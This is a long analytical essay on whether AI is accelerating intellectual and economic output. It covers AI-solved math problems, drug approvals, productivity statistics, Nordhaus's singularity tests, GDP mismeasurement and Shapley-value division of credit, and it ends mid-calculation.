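Counts that include minor problems mean much less. In late November a student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on a list of 57,410 open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many of the 2,616 "solved" problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Some of the results were already known, and some proofs answered a question that someone had mistranslated into Lean, which can check that a proof is valid but not that the translated question matches the original.

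### A lasting rate or a cleared backlog?

A sudden gain in ability produces a burst of solutions even if the long-run rate barely changes. Suppose a new model makes 1,000 old problems solvable, and mathematicians pose 50 new ones of the same difficulty each year. If AI clears the backlog in a year, it solves 1,050 problems that year and 50 in each later year, unless it improves again.

A fixed list of problems exaggerates the later fall, because the number solved must drop as the list runs out, whatever happens to mathematics as a whole. If AI kept solving 32 of djbinder's problems every six months, the remaining 68 would run out in about 13 months. If it solved 32 per cent of the remaining problems each time, the number solved in each six-month period would be 32, 22, 15 and 10.

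Some mathematicians expected the burst. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would soon "sweep through the literature" and settle thousands of conjectures. Good new problems may not appear fast enough to replace them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians invent new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so a machine that solves them without that struggle may also cut off the supply of new ones. A passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog compares using fruitful problems to mining a non-renewable resource.

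Secrecy could further slow the supply of new problems. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, reports that some colleagues have stopped posting preprints, and that trainees rush out papers for fear that someone with an AI system will finish their work first. Many new problems used to spread when people shared unfinished ideas, but Auffinger now advises students to be careful about doing so.

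On the other hand, AI did not solve only the problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the test of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The range of problems AI could solve also grew during the six months, since the October release had made only partial progress.

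New proofs can also help mathematicians solve other problems. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. Within a week, human mathematicians had adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

Much of the jump probably comes from clearing a backlog, so the rate of solving famous problems will fall once the reachable ones are gone. When that happens depends on how fast AI keeps improving, and nothing in the six-month record suggests that this improvement has stopped. A better test of the lasting rate would be how long problems that mathematicians pose from now on stay open.

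Mathematics also has outputs other than solutions. Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that its product is clarity and understanding rather than theorems. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* similarly distinguishes solving a problem from digesting the solution, which means working out why it is true and where else the idea applies. The computer-checked Riemann proof was still 300,000 lines long after its first round of cuts, and 76,000 after drastic compression. In September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Output measured by what mathematicians understand has accelerated less than the number of solved problems, because people still have to read the proofs.

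### Fields that need experiments

The fields closest to mathematics have changed most. Theoretical computer science, which also relies on proof, has had a series of major AI results too. In physics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity, according to Defector. Even a promising theory would have needed an experiment to confirm it.

The pace of discovery in biology often depends on new instruments. Auffinger, who has spent years talking to biologists, describes fields that appeared or died within a few years because of new tools such as CRISPR gene editing and cryo-electron microscopy. AI has provided at least one such tool. Researchers took half a century to work out the structures of about 200,000 proteins by experiment, and in 2022 Google DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million. The number of predicted structures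 rose about as suddenly as the number of solved problems in mathematics. But a predicted structure is a starting point for research, and many of the 200 million belong to proteins that nobody is studying.

Drug approvals show no comparable change. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an average of 44 new drugs a year from 2015 to 2019 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024, and the total for 2025 was in the same range. The average grew by about 2 per cent a year, while annual totals ranged from 22 to 59.

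Early trial results give some reason to expect AI to lead to more approved drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 drug candidates discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. The usual success rate is between 40 and 65 per cent. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten passed, about the same as for other drugs. If AI raised first-phase success from 50 to 85 per cent and changed nothing else, the same number of candidates would yield 70 per cent more approved drugs.

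Faster drug design cannot show up in approvals for years. If a drug normally takes four years to design and eight to test, a project that began in 2024 would finish in 2036. Halving the design time would bring that forward only to 2034, and even instant design would leave the eight years of tests.

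## Does the economy show an acceleration?

If people and machines are getting more useful thinking done, the economy should eventually produce more from the same workers and equipment. Economists therefore look for signs of faster thinking in statistics on output and productivity, but output and thinking don't always rise together. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to it, and a new drug adds nothing until patients can buy it. Output can also rise for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as a good harvest, and bottlenecks elsewhere in production can hold it back even when more thinking gets done.

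### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers think of better methods, but also when they get more equipment. Total factor productivity allows for the equipment:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − w × growth of capital − (1 − w) × growth of labour

Here w is capital's share of costs, and capital includes machines, buildings and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in American private business outside farming grew by 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent, of which hours worked contributed 0.4 points and a more skilled workforce most of the rest. These figures imply a w of about 0.375, so

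2.6 − 0.375 × 2.7 − 0.625 × 1.1 = 0.9 per cent

The Bureau, using unrounded data, puts total factor productivity growth at 0.8 per cent. Labour productivity grew by 2.2 per cent, as output grew by 2.6 per cent and hours worked by 0.4 per cent. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points of that 2.2, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and total factor productivity 0.8. The remaining 0.1 is due to rounding.

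Total factor productivity is what remains after the subtraction. It includes better ideas, but also economies of scale, workers moving to better firms, and measurement errors. It can also miss part of AI's effect, because when a firm buys AI servers and produces more, the formula attributes some of the gain to capital.

AI's effect on the economy so far should be hard to see. The growth in regular use at work would add roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to the growth of human thinking. If thinking work makes up a third of the economy, as Jones and Tonetti assume, that adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points to output growth. Suppose productivity growth typically strays from its trend by 1 point a year, and each year's deviation is independent. A lasting gain of 0.3 points would then take 44 years to reach twice the standard error of the average, while a gain of 3 points would exceed it in the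 first year. Productivity statistics can therefore rule out an explosion in growth quickly, but they can't soon show whether AI is helping a little.

### Recent productivity growth

American productivity growth has picked up since the 2010s, but only to about its rate in the 1990s. The table gives the Bureau's averages for private business outside farming.

| Growth a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 |
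|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The latest period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, and productivity growth has slowed within it. US labour productivity grew by 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to figures revised in November 2026 and reported in the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). It grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

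The 3.6 per cent in that headline is a single quarter's growth converted to an annual rate, and such figures are unreliable. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau revised growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent. The Bureau also revised second-quarter growth from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

Even averages over several years depend on where they start. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series that predates the November revisions, shows productivity falling by 1.6 per cent in 2022 and then growing by 2.3, 3.0 and 2.2 per cent over the next three years. Productivity grew by 2.5 per cent a year measured from 2022, but by 1.5 per cent a year measured from 2021, the same rate as in the 2010s.

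The recent growth may also have causes other than AI. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, points to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and 10 each produce $40. If five of the second group leave, average productivity rises by 3 per cent, although no individual worker produces more.

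Other rich countries show no common acceleration. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports that labour productivity across its mostly rich member countries grew by 1.2 per cent in 2024, slightly less than the 2010–19 average of 1.3 per cent. Between 2024 and 2025, productivity growth rose from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent in the European Union but fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent across the whole American economy. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts euro-area growth at 0.6 per cent in the year to early 2026, excluding Ireland, whose figures multinational companies distort. The OECD estimates that productivity in its member countries would now be 10 to 20 per cent higher if it had kept growing as it did before 2007.

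Comparisons between industries can detect a small effect sooner than national totals, because a recession or an energy shock affects many industries at once. The OECD cites a study of 31 countries by Bick and colleagues, in which industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth from 2022 to 2024 in both Europe and the United States. It also cites a study of 12,000 European firms, in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent.

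### Nordhaus's six tests

If growth is about to take off, other measures besides productivity should change too. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) models an economy that uses labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If firms can easily replace labour with information capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), a growing share of income goes to information capital. Since the economy also uses this capital to produce more of it, the growth rate keeps rising.

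One simulation held the number of workers constant, improved machines by 10 per cent a year and set the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on the simulation's chart. Labour's share of income fell towards zero, but wages rose sharply because total income grew much faster than labour's share fell.

Nordhaus drew five tests from this model and added a sixth to check whether the gains were missing from official statistics. The table shows his results for American data up to about 2015.

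| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1, and too uncertain to place above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
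| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Up, mostly because of intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show unexplained productivity gains | No broad gains | Negative |

The last test works because computers are an input to other industries. If statisticians underestimate how much better computers have become, the industries that buy them should seem to produce more from the same inputs.

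Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth reached that rate when capital's share of income passed 80 per cent. Extending the trend since 2000, he expected capital's share in the American economy to reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. He also expected information capital to take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", and kept that conclusion in the final version of the paper, published in 2021.

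Newer data barely change the projected date. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output in American business outside farming was 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The other 47 per cent went to capital and other income. If that share rose at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 per cent in 2096.

But a straight-line forecast can't predict an acceleration, because it assumes that the past trend will continue. If AI began to replace labour on a large scale, capital's share would rise faster. The recent rise in capital's share may also have little to do with computers. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement problems, and that nobody understood its causes well.

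### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows a similar set of 12 indicators in its Transformation Tracker, originally called the Takeoff Tracker. It kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because it has no timely data on them. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as machines multiplied, but it could eventually fall if each machine produced more and more.

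For each indicator, the Lab fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible histories with the same kind of random variation to get a range of values for the years after 2019. It calculates this range as if the trend had levelled off in 2010. The Lab counts the latest one-year average as mild evidence of a transformation if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the range, and as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against a transformation, and anything else is neutral.

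In the June 2026 version, seven indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. In July, real interest rates moved from neutral to mild evidence.

| Evidence in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Growth of output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; capital's share of what buyers pay for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
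| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; growth of electricity generation; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

Neither of the two measures of what buyers pay has risen. Both give the share of spending on an industry's products that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making the products, and the machines behind them, without any human labour.

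The strong evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the tracker counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Suppose a share stood at 33 per cent in 2010 and kept rising by 0.3 points a year, as it had before. It would reach 37.8 per cent in 2026. The tracker would compare this with a range centred on 33 per cent and might report strong evidence, although the rise had not sped up. The Lab chose this rule deliberately, since a long rise in capital's share could be part of a transformation, but the rule doesn't test for acceleration. Both indicators with strong evidence are continuing a long upward trend.

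If each of the 12 indicators had a 20 per cent chance of reaching the 80th percentile by luck, we would expect two or three to do so, but six did. Without the two long-running trends, four of the remaining ten did. If those ten were independent, four or more would reach it by luck about one time in eight.

A narrower sign may come from the labour market. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows the payrolls of 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT's launch, employment has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2 per cent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2 per cent in the least exposed. That age group made up only 7.4 per cent of the workers. Researchers also disagree about the cause. One study attributes the decline in junior hiring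 to remote work. Another, in Denmark, found the same pattern by age but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI.

### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether its chips later do useful work or sit idle. AI investment is therefore evidence about future cognitive capacity and investors' expectations, but not about how much thinking gets done.

Epoch AI calculates that American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP by early 2026. It also cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point, or almost 40 per cent, of economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half* reports a higher figure from the economist Jason Furman, who found that information-processing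 equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025. His category includes computers and software unrelated to AI.

Both figures can mislead, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and GDP excludes imports. ColoradoBiz reports that computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and imports $7.5 billion of equipment for it, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $2.5 billion. An investment category can therefore account for most of the growth in spending while adding much less to GDP.

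The value of the thinking itself is harder to find in GDP. When a bank pays for an AI service, the service is an input, and GDP includes only the final products that the bank sells. Using AI therefore raises output if it helps the bank serve more customers, but not if it only produces reports that nobody reads.

Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey proposed measuring the AI sector separately, as if it were a country that traded with the human economy. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), they estimated that the sector's American output was about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year, or 27-fold, after adjusting for quality. The growth came from more data centres, better chips and especially better algorithms. Conversable Economist (2026) explains that GDP already includes the dollar figure, but that this figure doesn't reflect the growing amount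 of computing each dollar buys.

How much such fast growth adds to GDP depends on which year's prices we use. Suppose the sector sells $250 billion worth of AI in each of two years, while prices fall so far that the quantity rises 27-fold. At the first year's prices, the second year's output would be worth $6.75 trillion, an increase equal to more than a fifth of the American economy. At the second year's prices, the first year's output would be worth about $9 billion, and the increase would equal about 0.8 per cent of the economy. The larger figure overstates the benefit, since nobody would have bought 27 times as much AI at the old price, while the smaller one understates it by valuing even the most useful answers at the new low price.

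### Which firms use AI, and which profit

Firms can gain from AI only if they use it, and estimates of how many do vary with the method. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of American businesses use AI, and over 60 per cent do in computing and publishing. The OECD cites 78 per cent for November 2025, with each firm weighted by its number of employees. These figures could both be right. If one firm with 780 employees uses AI and three others, with 220 employees between them, do not, then 25 per cent of firms use AI, but 78 per cent of employees work for a firm that does. Surveys also define AI differently, and they count a firm as a user even if only a few of its employees use AI.

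Profits have changed less than AI use. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The survey question didn't measure the size of the effect, so the total effect could have grown while the share stayed flat. Profits can also fail to reflect real gains. If every law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, competition may push down the price of a contract until customers receive the whole benefit, in which case output would rise without raising profits.

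### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that the same is now happening with AI, and that unmeasured AI output could eventually make up most economic activity. For example, if someone does their taxes with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $500, GDP falls by $500 even if the return is just as good. Economists have proposed three main reasons why gains might be missing.

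**Nvidia's missing income.** Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have understated recent American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, has foreign contractors make them, and sells them abroad to companies that build servers. American data centres then import the servers. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the finished server costs $50,000 per chip.

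| Per chip | What GDP should include | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the American data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Added to American GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The chip never crosses the American border on its way to the server maker, so customs officials record no export. Epoch AI checked the other categories where the income might appear and did not find it, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed the problem. Taiwan's accounts correctly exclude the income, so it is also missing from measured world output.

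The understatement of GDP growth depends on how fast Nvidia's profits grow. If profits levelled off, GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be correct. Epoch AI calculates that if profits kept growing exponentially, the error in the growth rate would approach 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028. Goldman Sachs earlier estimated that there had been $160 billion of mostly unrecorded AI activity since ChatGPT's launch, or about 0.2 percentage points a year (Fortune, 2025). The two estimates probably cover some of the same income, so adding them would double-count it.

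Correcting the Nvidia error would raise measured growth, but the missing income is payment for designing chips. It is evidence of companies' demand for computing power, not of how much useful thinking the chips do.

GDP leaves out the benefit people get from AI beyond what they pay for it, and many use it free or would pay far more than they do. Researchers estimate this benefit by asking people how much money they would need to give up AI for a time. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, estimates that it was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, or about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Nearly all of it has arisen since late 2022, so counting it would have added almost 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The net gain is smaller if AI partly replaced other free services, such as web search, whose benefits GDP also leaves out.

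**The productivity J-curve.** Firms often have to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology makes them more productive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in 2021 that official statistics miss much of this investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, tracing a J-shaped curve.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. In the first year, five of them redesign the firm's work around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million. In the second year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to $11 million. Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent and then rises by 16 per cent, although the new methods raised it by only 10 per cent. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the five employees going back to producing goods, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output.

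Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson said the United States was moving from this investment phase to a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The official figure is now 2.3 per cent, lower than in 2024. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, software investment grew by 11.1 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, but growth in total factor productivity slowed from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. That slowdown doesn't fit a harvest phase, though it could fit a continuing investment phase. But unless someone says in advance when the harvest phase should begin, the theory can explain both good and bad figures. The theory also predicts an initial dip in productivity, so it fits poorly with the 4 per cent rise at European firms soon after they adopted AI.

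The table compares these explanations with the simpler possibility that AI's effect on the economy is still small.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Nvidia income | Measures of national income, which include Nvidia's profits, grow faster than GDP | Official statisticians find the income in another category |
| Unpriced benefits | People demand more and more money to give up AI, while business productivity changes little | People readily give up AI for small payments |
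| J-curve | Firms that reorganised early look weak at first, then pull ahead | Those firms have no lead several years later |
| Small effect so far | Industries that use AI heavily grow slightly faster than others | National productivity growth rises by several points and stays there |

The first prediction is hard to check because estimates of national income also contain large errors. In early 2026 the official American estimate was 0.9 per cent lower than GDP, even though it includes Nvidia's profits.

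We can still limit how much acceleration the statistics could be missing. The Nvidia correction would add about 0.4 points to productivity growth in American business, which is a smaller base than the whole economy, and unpriced benefits would add about 0.2. Together they would raise the latest annual figure from 2.1 to about 2.7 per cent, the same as the average for 2000 to 2007. For the statistics to miss another 2 points of growth, firms' unmeasured investment in reorganisation would have to rise by 2 per cent of output every year. After three years the increase would total 6 per cent of output, more than four times what the country spends on AI data centres, hardware and networking.

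## How can gains be credited to AI, people or organisations?

When a firm buys AI, trains its staff, reorganises its work and then produces more, its accounts show a single rise in output. If each change has an independent effect, we can measure the effects separately and add them up. But if the changes strengthen one another, part of the gain comes from their combination, and we cannot credit that part to any one of them, however well we measure.

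### Why there is no unique division

Suppose a firm's weekly output depends on its people (P), an AI system (A) and a redesigned workflow (O, for organisation).

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| P | 10 |
| A | 2 |
| O | 0 |
| P and A | 13 |
| P and O | 11 |
| A and O | 3 |
| P, A and O | 20 |

Adding AI to people contributes 3 before the redesign (13 − 10) and 9 after it (20 − 11). The redesign contributes 1 without AI and 7 with it. All four figures are correct because each compares a different pair of cases.

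Two obvious ways to divide the 20 units fail. The first credits each input with what it produces alone, which gives 10 + 2 + 0 = 12 and leaves 8 units uncredited. Of those 8, 3 come from pairs of inputs, since each pair produces 1 more than its members do separately, and the other 5 are produced only when all three inputs are present. The second credits each input with what the firm would lose without it, which gives 17 + 9 + 7 = 33, or 13 more than the firm makes.

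In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide joint gains among the inputs that produce them. Each input's share is the gain from adding it to the inputs already present, averaged over every possible order of adding them.

| Order of arrival | Credit to P | Credit to A | Credit to O |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, A, O | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| P, O, A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| A, P, O | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| A, O, P | 17 | 2 | 1 |
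| O, P, A | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| O, A, P | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 12.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 |

The averages add up to 20, apart from rounding. The method splits each joint gain equally among the inputs that create it. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits sum to the total, inputs that contribute identically get equal credit, an input that never adds anything gets none, and the credits for two separate products can be added together.

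This gives accountants the same answer whichever input they list first, but it is a poor guide to decisions. If the firm cancels its AI contract, it loses 9, not 4.67. A similar firm that buys AI without redesigning anything gains 3.

The split also depends on which inputs are counted separately. If the firm treats AI and the redesign as one "technology programme", the programme gets 6.5 and people get 13.5, although production is unchanged. The average also gives equal weight to orders that could never happen, such as AI arriving at a firm with no people. If people must come first, they get 10, AI gets 6 and the redesign gets 4.

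The same choice arises when statistical studies divide predictive accuracy among variables. In Shin's comparison of countries, AI preparedness was added to the model after human capital, and a variable added last gets credit only for what the others leave unexplained. Shin therefore also used a decomposition that doesn't depend on the order.

In practice, the harder problem is getting the data. Calculating the Shapley value in the example requires all seven outputs, but most firms observe only two of them, their output before (10) and their output now (20).

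### How much does organisation matter?

Better management can raise output without new technology. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The consultants introduced routine practices such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with plants that got little help.

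Management also affects how much a firm gets from computers. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that American multinationals in Europe got more output from their information technology than other multinationals. The same was true of workplaces that American firms had taken over. Bloom and colleagues traced most of the advantage to how firms hired, promoted and rewarded people. This evidence is weaker than a trial because firms choose which workplaces to buy. But it fits the example, where the redesign is worth more once the technology is there.

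National statistics hardly record management or work redesign. Shin cites field experiments in which gains from the same tool depended on how people organised work around it, but Shin's own measure leaves out both inputs. Any effect of better management is then counted under another input, often AI.

### What can look like a better model

AI systems often improve because of changes outside the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tries to prove theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes four versions built around the same main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simplest version lets the model write proof steps, read Lean's error messages and try again. The most complete version adds a specialised prover and a shared pool of proof sketches that other agents rate and rank.

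The full version attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. The simplest version later proved the same nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones. For these nine, the extra machinery therefore reduced the cost but wasn't needed to find a proof. The comparison doesn't show whether the simple version would have solved any of the 344 problems that the full one failed to solve. Both versions used Lean's error messages, so the comparison can't measure how much those messages contributed.

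More computing per task can have the same effect as a better model. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. In the AlphaProof Nexus tests, success on harder problems rose as more agents worked on them. If a score rises because a laboratory used 20 times as much computing, AI has still achieved more, but we shouldn't credit the gain to a better model.

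People who sort good answers from bad ones contribute too, and their work is easy to miss when a company announces only its successes. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that Google DeepMind ran its Aletheia system on 700 open Erdős problems. Of 200 answers that could be clearly graded, 68.5 per cent were wrong and only 6.5 per cent were useful, so mathematicians had to read about 15 answers for each useful one.

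User skill matters as well, though training does not always help. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared three groups of management consultants: one without AI, one with GPT-4, and one with the same model and a short training session. On a task that suited the model, quality was 38 per cent higher with GPT-4 than without AI, and 42.5 per cent higher with GPT-4 and training. On a task chosen to mislead the model, 84.5 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had training.

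Data can be the missing input instead. Anthropic's *agents in biology* warns that retrieving coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can invalidate an analysis. If curators label a database's records more clearly, the same agent makes fewer mistakes, and a benchmark would show this as progress in AI.

Firms and people who adopt AI also differ from those who don't. Suppose adopters' output grew by 6 per cent a year before they adopted AI and 8 per cent after, while other firms' growth rose from 2 to 3 per cent over the same period. Adopters now grow 5 percentage points faster than other firms, but 4 points of that gap existed before they adopted AI, so at most 1 point is due to AI.

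Experts add value by choosing problems, and how much they add depends on how many attempts the budget allows. Suppose that AI can solve 60 per cent of 100 suitable problems and 5 per cent of 900 others. If the budget allows ten attempts, an expert who picks ten suitable problems gets six solutions, while a random choice gets about one. If the budget allows an attempt at all 1,000 problems, AI solves 105 with or without the expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates this kind of judgement by having people and models choose experiments for the same coding agent to run.

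### Which research designs separate the effects?

Each design below would find something different in the example firm.

| Design | What it would find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access to AI | 3 before the redesign, or 9 after it | Describes only the workflow in use at the time |
| Factorial trial of AI and workflow | 3 and 9, and so the interaction | Needs many more participants |
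| Same model, different tools over time | The effect of the tools | Companies withdraw old models |
| Staggered adoption across firms | Up to 10, the effect of everything that changed | Firms often change several things at once |

Randomising access to AI gives the cleanest estimate of its effect in existing conditions. For example, Cui and colleagues' experiments with a coding assistant found a gain of 26 per cent. Trials that randomise individuals tend to miss the larger effect AI can have when work is reorganised around it, because a team can't reorganise its shared work around AI when half its members aren't allowed to use it. To measure that larger effect, researchers would have to randomise whole teams or firms.

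A factorial trial varies two things separately, which produces four groups. In the example the groups would produce 10, 13, 11 and 20, and the interaction would be

20 − 13 − 11 + 10 = 6

The Procter & Gamble trial used this design, varying both AI and teamwork. AI raised the quality of an individual's ideas by 0.37 standard deviations but a pair's by only 0.15 (0.39 − 0.24). The interaction was −0.22, so AI and a colleague partly replaced each other. With four equal groups, researchers need four times as many participants to estimate an interaction as precisely as an average effect, which helps explain why such trials are rare.

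Researchers can separate a model's contribution from that of its tools by keeping one of them fixed. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems. The model solved 11 per cent through an ordinary command line and 18 per cent through an interface designed for it, or 64 per cent more. Repeating such a test each year would show how much of AI's progress comes from tools. The answer could still depend on whether researchers upgrade the model or the tools first, because developers now train models to use particular tools, and an old model may gain little from a new tool.

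Staggered adoption lets researchers compare those who get AI early with those who get it later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method in the customer-support study and found a 15 per cent gain. It works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which is easier to believe when one company sets the timetable than when each firm decides for itself when to adopt.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces to payroll records, and compared employers that encouraged the use of chatbots with those that didn't. Where employers encouraged it, 83 per cent of workers used chatbots, compared with 47 per cent elsewhere. But by 2024 chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the margins of error ruled out effects above 1 per cent. The records don't measure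 output, so people may have produced more without earning more.

### A proof with one human collaborator

None of these designs can be used on a single discovery, because it happens only once. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns extended number systems where a number may factor into primes in more than one way. The class group of such a system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. For certain systems, the conjecture predicts that the part of the class group determined by a chosen odd prime has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 in 1971 but not for any larger prime.

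The new 191-page paper proves the conjecture for 5. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that two systems of agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and visiting researcher at DeepMind, guided them and was their only human collaborator. One of the systems, Cogentic, also wrote the whole Lean version of the proof. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers credit Cogentic with generating the arguments.

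To divide the credit we would need to know what the agents could have done without Pagano. Count the proof as 1, assume that Pagano could not have found it alone in the same time, and write q for the probability that the agents could. The Shapley values are then

agents: (1 + q) ÷ 2

Pagano: (1 − q) ÷ 2

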